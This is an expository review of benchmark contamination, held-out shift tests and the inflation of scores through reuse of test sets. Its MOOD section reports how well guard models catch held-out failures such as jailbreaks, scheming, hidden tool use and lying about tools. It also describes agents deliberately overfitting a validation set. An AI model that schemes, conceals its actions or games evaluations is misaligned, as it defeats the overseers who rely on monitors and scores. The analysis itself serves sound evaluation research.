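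A canary string is a unique sequence of characters placed in a benchmark's files. Developers can remove any document containing the string from their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on one of those files. OpenAI recommends strict filtering of this kind, along with password protection for published tests. The string doesn't help if a developer ignores it or if somebody copies a question into a forum post without it.

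Another approach is to write a new test from scratch that matches the original in style and difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and called the new set GSM1k. A model that had memorised GSM8K problems should do worse on GSM1k. Several families of models did, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both. The comparison does not require access to the training data, but it depends on the two tests being equally hard, and the new test can also leak into training data once it is published. The comparison also cannot detect training on the same type of problem, because that raises both scores equally.

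Testers can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to text to look for signs that it was trained on a test question. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that a multiple-choice question means the same thing whatever the order of its options. Four options can be arranged in 24 ways. If a model gives the published order a higher probability than all 23 others, the method marks the question as leaked.

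To check this, they trained a Llama 2 model on 500 questions from the MMLU benchmark, then mixed these with 500 others left out of that training. The method classified 90.9% of the 1,000 questions correctly after ten passes through the training questions, and 71.0% after a single pass. Without the assumption that the training data used the published order, accuracy after one pass was about 51%, no better than chance. Web-scale training often includes a document only a few times, so low accuracy after one pass is a serious weakness.

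The method also raises false alarms. The precision and recall published for one pass of extra training imply that it flagged about 98 of the 500 questions left out of that training, or 20%. If all orders of the four answer options were equally natural, the original order would rank first by chance for one question in 24, or about 4%. The rate may be higher because many questions have a natural order, such as numbers from smallest to largest, or because Llama 2's original training data already included some of MMLU.

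All these checks look for traces of particular test items. Researchers need to control the training data to find out how training on the same type of situation affects a model's behaviour.

### How web-scale training dissolved a shift

The clearest experiment of this kind comes from image recognition. Researchers used to train image classifiers on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, and test them on renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The classifiers did badly. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions from the web, did far better. The web contains many drawings, so CLIP had probably seen these styles in training, but many researchers took its performance as evidence that it could generalize to unfamiliar styles.

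*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "sample contamination", the presence of test images or near-duplicates in the training data, from "domain contamination", the presence of other images in the same style. An earlier study had addressed only sample contamination. It removed close duplicates of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that the model still performed well, which seemed to rule out contamination. However, the 2024 paper found that at least 6.4% of the filtered dataset, more than 11 million images, still consisted of renditions.

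To remove the style itself, they first labelled 19,000 random images from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, and 12,000 images from standard test sets. The labels were natural, rendition or ambiguous, depending mainly on whether the image kept fine textures such as fur or bark. They used 13,000 of the LAION labels to train classifiers and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted into a category belonged there. They then ran the classifiers on about 200 million LAION images and left out everything doubtful, which produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind.

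They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Natural only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images swapped for renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The ratio of rendition accuracy between models trained with and without renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million images as for 57 million, so more photographs did not close the gap.

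The last row of the table indicates that accuracy fell because the filter removed renditions, not because it also removed many ambiguous images and so reduced variety. The models in that row trained on the same narrow pool of natural images, and adding renditions was enough to restore their accuracy. The 17.81% may even be too high, because a filter with 98% precision could have let through about a million images of the wrong kind. Still, the photographs did teach the model something about drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with more natural images in training needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

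The original CLIP is a reasonable choice for sorting drawings because its training data included them. The mistake was to treat its score as evidence about styles that were not in that data. The test images were a distribution shift for models trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on web data that already included similar images.

Retraining a large model to answer each such question is very expensive. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, tried the cheaper option of training CLIP further to make it forget certain styles. Accuracy on one set of sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a version given the same extra training without the forgetting step. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was also lower, at 48.8% compared with 52.0%. The method trains the model to treat images in the unwanted styles like random noise. A model that had never seen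 a sketch would not have been trained to do this, so the result is only a rough guide to how it would behave.

### MOOD: restricting the training set

Anyone who tests a finished language model for unfamiliar safety failures faces the same difficulty as those who tested CLIP on sketches. Developers have already trained the model on huge collections of known failures, and they will probably add any newly discovered failure to the next version's training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead chose seven known types of failure, built a training set without them, and trained their own safety classifiers on it. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

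The classifiers are guard models, which read a conversation and estimate the probability that it is unsafe. Their training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The excluded failures include jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), insecure code, extreme flattery and "scheming", in which a model's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful plan. In another, a model lies about a tool it cannot use, and in another it conceals that it has used a tool. The last is "controlling", in which a model subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

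Feng and colleagues set each classifier's alarm threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations it caught. They also added two detectors that measure how unfamiliar a conversation is, whether or not it is harmful. One uses perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations assigns the wording a low probability. The other uses the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), where z is the guard model's internal representation of a conversation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of these representations for safe training conversations. The combined score is the guard's score plus λ times the unfamiliarity score. They set λ as high as possible without lowering recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they did not use the excluded failures to set it.

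The next table gives recall for guards based on Google's Gemma 2 9B. It also shows how often a language model acting as judge found the excluded failure in a sample of the guard's training conversations.

| Excluded failure | Matches in guard training data | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 2.9% | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
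| Hidden tool use | 0.7% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 0.4% | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 0.3% | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 7.8% | 82.7% | 89.7% |

The guard alone caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. Feng and colleagues summarise the improvement as a rise in average recall from 39% to 45%. The exact averages were 38.8% for the guard alone, 44.8% with the Mahalanobis detector, and 45.7% with both detectors. These averages can be reproduced only by counting the familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth category. Across just the seven excluded types, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2% with both detectors. The gain is slightly larger than in the eight-category average, but recall is clearly lower.

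The leakage audit is less reassuring than its summary suggests. Feng and colleagues write that matches in the training data were usually below 1% and mostly errors by the judge. But the rate for controlling was 7.8%, or roughly 6,600 conversations if the sample was representative. Their printed examples of judge errors are all test conversations that the judge failed to recognise, so they do not show that the matches in the training data were mistakes. The guard caught controlling more often than any other failure, but the possible leakage makes its 82.7% result weak evidence of generalization. Leakage is a much less likely explanation for the near-zero results for tools and code, because it should have raised them.

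A more basic objection is that the guards started from models pretrained on web text, which surely includes jailbreaks and insecure code. Feng and colleagues accept that some of the failures are not new to the pretrained models, but they argue that a guard learns which behaviour counts as harmful mainly from later training, and cite the low recall as support. This is convincing for insecure code, because the guard flagged none of the test conversations, whatever the model had read about security flaws. It is less convincing for jailbreaks, where nobody can say how much of the 46.3% came from pretraining. The LAION results are a reason for caution because they show how much earlier exposure can contribute to an apparently general skill.

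MOOD can also be used to measure how much training on a related type of failure helps. When Feng and colleagues added the hidden-tool conversations to the training set, recall on lying about tools rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Training on all six other types raised recall on scheming to 81.6%, but raised recall on insecure code only to 1.9%. A developer who claims that a guard catches new kinds of deception should therefore say which kinds were in its training data.

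A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can also flag safe ones. The researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, and the guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them. Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6%. That was a sensible fix, but it meant Swahili was no longer a held-out condition. The 7.6% therefore doesn't show how the detector would treat safe conversations in another language, such as Quechua.

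Part of the improvement in recall may also depend on a choice made with the test results available. Feng and colleagues compared six ways of computing the Mahalanobis distance on the same test sets and used the best one in their main results. It reached 44.8%, while the other five reached 39.3% to 40.6%, barely above the guard alone.

A restricted training set gives researchers much better control over what a guard has been exposed to, but they can only test guards they built for the purpose. MOOD shows how well this kind of training transfers to new failures, but it does not measure the safety of guards that companies have trained on larger datasets and deployed.

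### A fingerprint for one kind of leak

Contamination usually makes a system look better than it is, but it can make a detector of unfamiliar inputs look worse. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a case in which such a detector, tested on scanned documents, scored an AUROC of 0.326. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar item as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

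The test used memos as its unfamiliar documents, but the underlying model had already trained on memos, and the fit set (the examples that show the detector what is normal) also included them. The detector correctly treated the memos as ordinary, but the test counted this as an error. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911. The leak had caused the failure, although interpreting a failed test normally requires fewer assumptions than interpreting a passed one.

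Balachandran turned the pattern into a check that needs no retraining of the model. It computes two AUROCs from the model's internal representations. The first is for a simple classifier that uses labels to separate the "unfamiliar" class from the rest. The second is the higher AUROC of two detectors that have no labels and see only the fit set. The check raises an alarm if the first is at least 0.95 and the second is below 0.65. The reasoning is that a model almost perfectly separates a class it has trained on, while a detector with that class in its fit set does not flag it as unusual. A class that is new and hard to detect will often be hard to separate even with labels.

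In a controlled trial on image models, the check detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean settings. Both missed leaks involved the cat class. The 52 settings came from only four trained models, so these rates are less certain than 52 independent tests would make them. A more reliable version of the check removes the suspect class from the fit set and scores that class again. Across the 20 leaked settings, the better detector's score ranged from 0.25 to 0.78 with the class in the fit set and from 0.81 to 1.00 without it.

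Balachandran then audited 24 standard pairings of familiar and unfamiliar image datasets. The check flagged one, in which a model trained on the 100 fine categories of CIFAR-100 was tested on the ten broad categories of CIFAR-10. Balachandran considers this a hard pairing, not a leak, because the fine categories largely cover the broad ones. Both numbers were close to their thresholds, and the check did not flag the same pairing for a second model with a different design.

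The audit is good evidence that these standard pairings avoid this mistake. It provides little evidence about contamination in general, because the check tests for a class in the detector's fit set and cannot reveal what was in the model's earlier pretraining data. The check is also not very sensitive in some settings. It flagged the original memo leak in only two of five runs when applied as recommended, using the model's final internal representation.

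## When scores on the held-out condition guide development

A held-out condition can influence a system even when none of its data is used for training. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a driving system in Town 1, tests each of them in Town 2, and releases the version that does best there. Choosing a version by its Town 2 scores is selection leakage, and it violates the third premise of a held-out shift test, that scores on the condition did not guide development. If the team also uses each round of scores to decide what to try next, that is adaptive reuse.

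Information from the held-out condition can leak into development in small, unintended ways, as it did when Feng and colleagues chose among six distance formulas. It is hard to estimate how much such choices inflate a score.

### Fitting the items and fitting the shift

Developers who keep the model version with the highest score on a test of 200 harmful requests written in the ROT13 cipher can make two mistakes. They may fit the items, by choosing a version that happens to do well on these 200 requests but is no better than its rivals on ROT13 requests in general. Or they may fit the shift, by choosing a version that handles ROT13 well but handles other disguises badly.

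Let S be the score on the test items, C the system's true rate of safe behaviour in the tested condition, and R its true rate across all the conditions that the safety claim covers. Then

S − R = (S − C) + (C − R).

Fitting the test items inflates S − C, and fitting the shift inflates C − R. A larger test reduces only the first difference. With a million ROT13 requests, S would match C almost exactly, but the developers still wouldn't know how the model handles requests disguised in other ways.

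Statisticians have worked out how often a test set can be safely reused, but their guarantees apply only to S − C. The guarantees assume that the test items and future cases come from the same source, whereas a held-out shift test exists because future cases may come from a different one.

### Three ways to choose a model

Research on "domain generalization", where a domain is what this reference calls a condition, provides the best evidence on fitting the shift. A system trains on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and is then tested on another, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) notes that many papers in the field did not explain how researchers chose hyperparameters, the settings of the learning process such as its step size. Some researchers might therefore have chosen them by looking at the test domain.

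Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test bed called DomainBed to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets. For each method and test domain they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They then compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations.

- **Training-domain validation.** The researchers set aside 20% of the images from each training domain, pool them, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on the pool. This makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains.
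- **Leave-one-domain-out.** For each combination of settings, they train one model per training domain, leaving that domain out and scoring the model on it. They choose the settings with the best average and retrain on all the training domains. This makes sense if the training and test domains are all samples from some wider population of domains.
- **Test-domain validation, or the "oracle".** They choose the settings with the highest accuracy on images from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard this as a valid way to run a benchmark. They included it for comparison, limited it to 20 queries per method, and did not let it stop training early at a favourable moment.

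All three depend on an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains, and nobody can check that assumption without data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a training method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

### How the gains on Colored MNIST vanished

Colored MNIST shows most clearly how much the choice of rule can matter. The system must sort handwritten digits, each in one of two colours, into two classes. A digit's shape is a fairly good guide to its class in every domain. Its colour is also a guide, but the strength and direction of that link change between domains, so a system that relies on colour can do well in training and very badly in the test.

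Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method meant to avoid this by learning features for which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. The table compares its average accuracy on Colored MNIST with that of ordinary training, which minimises the error over all the training data.

| How the researchers chose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Lead of IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
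| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | −0.2 points |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 2.1 points |
| Test-domain oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 11.7 points |

IRM looks like a large advance with the oracle, but it has no advantage with training-domain validation. The 20 combinations of settings included some that made IRM work, but the researchers could not find them without seeing the test domain. Training-domain validation favours models that use colour, because colour helps in the training domains. A developer preparing a system for unknown conditions cannot see those conditions either, and so should expect something like the 51.8%.

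Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than guessing on Colored MNIST, although it looks like the most careful of the rules that don't use the test domain. One likely reason is that the dataset has only three domains, which is too few for this rule. With one reserved for the test and another left out for validation, each trial model trained on a single domain, so its training data couldn't show that the link between colour and class varies.

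For oracle selection, the researchers chose settings using 20% of the images in the test domain and measured final accuracy on the other 80%. Fitting the settings to particular images cannot explain IRM's rise from 51.8% to 70.2%, because the images used for the final score were not used to choose the settings. The researchers fitted the settings to the shift between the training and test domains, and testing on new images from the same test domain could not reveal this.

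Colored MNIST is artificial and exaggerates the effect. Across all seven datasets, the oracle raised accuracy by only about two points on average. With ordinary training, the gain was 5.5 points on Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations, but 0.1 points on rotated digits. On one dataset of household objects, the oracle did slightly worse than training-domain validation.

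The leak was still large enough to change the ranking. Averaged over the seven datasets, IRM scored lower than ordinary training with training-domain validation (66.0% against 67.0%) but higher with the oracle (69.2% against 68.9%). That lead came entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM was almost two points behind even with the oracle.

### Choosing on several conditions at once

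One remedy is to use the same settings for several test conditions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, using two datasets with six domains each. The domains are picture styles in DomainNet, and backgrounds and surroundings in NICO++. The researchers trained on three domains and tested on the other three. They defined the leak as the accuracy with oracle selection minus the accuracy with validation on the training domains, and measured it with oracle selection based on one, two or three test domains together.

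| Test domains | Leak with one domain | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 points | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoors, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The leak shrank by 24–53% with two domains and by 35–79% with three. Some reduction was bound to occur, because settings shared across domains cannot beat those an oracle chooses separately for each domain. The useful finding is the size of the reduction, which varied a good deal. In three of the four groups, more than half of the leak remained even with three test domains.

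The measure also leaves out how well the chosen model would do in a further domain, which is what matters most for a safety claim. Yu and colleagues show that a shared choice fits each test domain less closely. A tester could use the same data to measure performance in a further domain by choosing settings on grass and outdoor scenes and then reporting accuracy on water scenes only.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, used a design of this kind for models trained on hospital data. They reserved one environment for choosing the model and another for the final test. In some experiments they also added a misleading feature, a copy of the correct answer that was randomly made wrong. The copy was wrong 90% of the time in the test environment, 50% in the validation environment, and less than 50% in most of the training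 environments.

The researchers made the choice without using the test environment, but they could place the validation environment between training and test only because they already knew which way the test would shift. Such knowledge gives a developer an advantage, and a safety report should disclose it.

Information about the test domain can also leak in before the search for settings begins. Yu and colleagues point out that a researcher who has seen test-domain results can narrow the range of settings to those that work there, then follow an honest procedure within that range. The official search would make few or no queries to the test domain, but its outcome would still depend on the results seen earlier. They changed the range for one method themselves because its training error would not fall. This was legitimate, since training error contains no information about the test domain.

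Their revised benchmark gave quite different rankings. The method Fishr, which its developers had proposed under the DomainBed rules, fell from third place to eighth, while RSC, another method, rose from seventh to second. The researchers had changed both the number of test domains and how the networks were pretrained, so the results cannot show how much each change contributed. If they had changed only the number of test domains, the new rankings would be strong evidence that methods had adapted to the old benchmark.

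### How reuse fits the items

A much older problem remains even without distribution shift. A test score is accurate if the model does not depend on the test items. Once developers act on a score, later models do depend on those items, even if the developers have never seen them.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated how far this can go with data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly be right more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst then followed a common procedure:

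1. Measure how strongly each attribute correlates with the label, once on the training set and once on the holdout set.
2. Keep an attribute only if the two correlations have the same sign and both exceed the size that chance typically produces.
3. Let up to 500 of the surviving attributes vote on the label of each example.

The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set. On fresh data it was no better than a coin toss.

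The 63% comes from many small chance correlations adding up. Chance correlations in a set of 10,000 have a standard deviation of 0.01. About 5% of the attributes, or 500, will pass the filter by luck, and their average holdout correlation is about 0.015. Each one predicts almost nothing alone, but together they shift the total vote towards the right answer by 500 × 0.015, or about 7.6. The total varies randomly with a standard deviation of √500, or about 22, so the shift is 0.34 standard deviations. This makes the vote correct on about 63% of the holdout examples.

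A safety developer might try hundreds of small changes to a system's instructions and keep each one that slightly raises the refusal score. Hardt (2015) warns in *The reusable holdout* that a company's internal benchmark can become unreliable when staff repeatedly use it to test improvements before deploying them.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose that analysts access the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program compares the quantity's values on the training and holdout sets. If the two are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout value with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold. The noise limits how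 much any single holdout item can influence the answers, a property known as differential privacy.

In the experiment with random labels, the program prevented the false discovery. In a second experiment, the researchers linked 20 of the attributes to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

Hardt says that the number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the number of holdout items. In the full theory, this limit applies only to uses where the analyst has overfitted. The analyst can make far more checks when there is no overfitting, because those checks reveal so little about the holdout items.

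Thresholdout in its usual form does not suit a held-out shift test, because it uses up its budget whenever the training and holdout values differ, and under a real shift they will nearly always differ. A system that is safe in 99% of familiar cases and 80% of shifted ones would use up one unit of budget at every query, even without any overfitting. Dwork and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds if the first value comes from a source other than the training set. A tester could therefore ask developers to predict the shifted score in advance and deduct from the budget only when the prediction is wrong. Even then, Thresholdout would protect against overfitting to the test items but not to the shift itself.

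### The Ladder and the price of feedback

A simpler approach is to limit what the developers learn. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt devised the Ladder in 2015 for machine learning competitions. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter version that tells the developer only whether the new model beat the best so far.

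The benefit follows from counting. For one model fixed in advance, the chance that its score on n independent items differs from its true rate by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Now suppose that the feedback could have taken only M different forms. The developers could then have ended up with at most M different models, whatever their strategy. The chance that the score is off by more than ε for any of them is at most M times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

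ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

The margin depends on the logarithm of M, so even a huge number of possible histories widens it fairly little. Bertran and colleagues work through a case with 50 queries, at most seven improvements and 5,000 test items. They want 95% confidence in all seven scores together, so they set δ to 0.05/7 for each. The first submission always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier score to beat. Only one history can lead to it, so M = 1 and the margin is 2.4 points. The six later improvements could fall anywhere among the remaining 49 queries, so the seventh has 13,983,816 possible histories and a margin of 4.7 points.

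Safety tests often have far fewer than 5,000 items, so the next table also applies the formula to a test with 200 items. It also includes a test used only once, and a developer who sees the exact score after each of the 50 queries.

| What the developer sees | Margin with 5,000 items | Margin with 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing before one final test | 1.9 points | 9.6 points |
| One-bit Ladder, first improvement | 2.4 points | 11.9 points |
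| One-bit Ladder, seventh improvement | 4.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Exact scores for all 50 queries | 20.7 points | 82 points |

Suppose a system behaves safely on 95% of 200 items after seven improvements. With a margin of 23.5 points, its true rate in that condition could be as low as 71.5%. The formula is pessimistic for scores near 100%, and Bertran and colleagues also give a tighter version, which would put the lower limit at about 78%. A developer could not claim 90% on either calculation.

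The last row shows that this method of counting can no longer rule out a very large error, not that exact scores usually inflate a result by 82 points. Replacing exact scores with one-bit answers makes a guarantee possible, but only if someone other than the developer holds the items and enforces the limit on queries.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent samples from the condition. If the 200 requests are 20 versions of each of ten originals, the effective sample size is closer to ten. The margin applies to C, the true rate in the tested condition, and no entry in the table limits how far C can be from R.

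### Why benchmarks have held up

Researchers have reused popular test sets for years without limiting feedback, but scores on them have mostly not become as inflated as the theory suggests they should. Bertran and colleagues summarise two large studies from 2019. Rebecca Roelofs and others examined more than a hundred machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle. They compared the rankings that entrants could see during a competition with the final rankings on separate data and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Benjamin Recht and others followed the original procedures to collect new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too.

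The second study is more reassuring about rankings than about safety claims because, as with the re-split driving recordings, the models mostly kept their order but not their scores. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports drops of 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. The usual explanation is that the images changed slightly, not that the models had overfitted to the old ones. So a team that tried to recreate the same condition produced a shift large enough to lower scores by more than ten points.

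Bertran and colleagues tested one explanation for the lack of overfitting, that successful models are easy to describe. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the resulting model can often be described by a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning schedule. There are relatively few short descriptions, so M is small even if the researcher looked at many scores along the way.

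They tested this with AI research agents, which, unlike human researchers, can start again with no memory of earlier work. An "explorer" agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, improved a model over up to several hundred rounds while seeing its validation scores. Another agent summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments). A fresh "reproducer" agent received only this summary and the training data. Across eight datasets, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With an empty summary, it only matched the explorer's first attempt. In a separate experiment, explorers that saw one-bit feedback did as well as those that saw full scores.

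The researchers also deliberately provoked overfitting by giving explorers direct access to the validation items and telling them to maximise the validation score, whatever it took. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Reproducers working from 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64. Failure to reproduce was therefore a good sign of overfitting, at least when the overfitting was this blatant.

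This is persuasive evidence about ordinary development, but not a guarantee. Even for 32 tokens, the formula gives a loose margin of about 20 points if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the test has 5,000 items. The margin also covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The agents may have seen some of these well-known datasets in pretraining, a possibility Bertran and colleagues accept they cannot fully rule out.

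Compressibility does not prevent overfitting to the particular shift used in the held-out condition. For example, the rule "Refuse anything written in ROT13" is very short. A model that follows it will do well on new ROT13 requests, so it has not overfitted the individual test items, but it may fail on every other cipher. The agent experiments could not reveal this kind of failure because all the data within each task came from the same source.

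### Tuning openly on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much choosing hyperparameters on the test set inflates test accuracy. They used five datasets, with eight network designs for each. For each design, they ran 30 trials with different data splits and tried 30 random hyperparameter settings per trial, training 36,000 models in total. They compared the test accuracy of the setting that did best on the test set with that of the setting that did best on a validation set. The table gives the inflation averaged over the eight designs.

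| Dataset | Examples available for all splits | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 2,767 | 1.8 points |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 1.1 points |
| MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) | 4,076 | 1.3 points |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 9,594 | 0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 60,000 | 0.1 points |

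For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and dataset, the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between trials. It was generally larger where there was less data, as expected from the formula for the margin, and safety tests are often small.

The rankings barely changed when every design was tuned on the test set. Two pairs of adjacently ranked designs swapped places, and the best design stayed the same on all five datasets. When only one design at a time was tuned on the test set, 18 of the 40 designs overtook a competitor. A safety comparison between companies is therefore misleading if only one company has tuned on the test.

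These results cover a mild form of reuse. The researchers drew all 30 settings at random, so no score influenced the next attempt, and Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a more adaptive search could inflate results further. Their test data also came from the same source as their training data.

Choosing the best of 30 settings on an unshifted test raised accuracy by at most 2.8 points for any design. In DomainBed, choosing among 20 settings on a shifted test raised IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST by 18.4 points. The datasets differ and Colored MNIST is an extreme case, so the ratio between the two gains means little. But the smaller gain is no reassurance about held-out shift tests, where selecting on even a few evaluations can raise scores much more.

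### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let some companies, but not others, test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

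To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. A company that published only the higher score would still have gained places through luck alone. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be, on average, about 21 points above the model's true level.

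The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. The same margins make it hard to say how much of this gap was luck. Some of it may have arisen because one version suited Arena voters better, which would be a case of fitting the shift. Another experiment suggests that models can adapt to the Arena in particular. When the researchers raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

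Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for a simulation of the same effect, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The experiment with identical copies does not depend on that simulation.

Developers can do the same with safety scores. A developer could run ten versions of a model through a safety test and publish only the best result, which would look to a reader like the result of a single test.

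### When a suite reports many criteria

Safety evaluations usually report several scores, with separate ones for, say, compliance with harmful requests, needless refusals, privacy violations and deception. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that reporting several scores weakens one of the main reasons for trusting reused benchmarks.

The Ladder works because new records are rare, and developers who react only to clear records behave much as if they were using it. With several criteria, far more submissions can count as the best. Suppose models are scored on two error rates, harmful compliance and needless refusal. Model A scores 0.1 and 0.9, B scores 0.4 and 0.4, and C scores 0.9 and 0.1. A is best for someone who cares only about harmful compliance, B for someone who cares about both errors equally, and C for someone who cares only about needless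 refusal. All three are record holders, so a leaderboard that serves every user has to release information about each of them.

Allouah and Duchi calculate how large a test must be to track the best score accurately over k submissions when users may weight d criteria however they like. The required size grows in proportion to log k for a fixed number of criteria, but in proportion to √k once d exceeds a constant multiple of log k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million therefore doubles the number of items needed in the first case and multiplies it by about 32 in the second. The √k growth applies even if the leaderboard reveals only the name of a model close to the best. The result describes the worst case over all possible strategies, and its constants are unknown, so nobody can use it to say that a suite with eight criteria is safe and one with 12 is not.

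They also attacked copies of four real benchmarks for language models. The attacker takes two existing models and creates thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigns every question to one of the two. Because the assignments are random, any router that looks unusually good has been lucky with the test items. The attacker keeps the routers that get favourable feedback and builds a final router that follows their majority vote on each question. Dwork and colleagues used a very similar vote to combine attributes in their experiment.

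In one version of the attack, the leaderboard released only new records in the overall score. In the other, it released a router's scores on every task unless an earlier submission had scored at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. The attacker made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other leaderboards. The gap in the table is the difference between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions, at the 90th percentile of 250 trials. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

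| Benchmark | Gap, overall score only | Gap, scores by task | False winners, overall score only | False winners, scores by task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.86 points | 6.36 points | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 7.22 points | 10.54 points | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2.00 points | 4.62 points | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 3.48 points | 11.93 points | 61.2% | 100% |

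No final router ranked first on the held-out questions. Feedback on separate tasks made the attack more effective on all four benchmarks, but the attack also worked with feedback on the overall score. Releasing only clear improvements, as the original Ladder does, made the attack less effective. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8.4% for the overall score and 66.8% for separate tasks. Larger thresholds also hide some real improvements.

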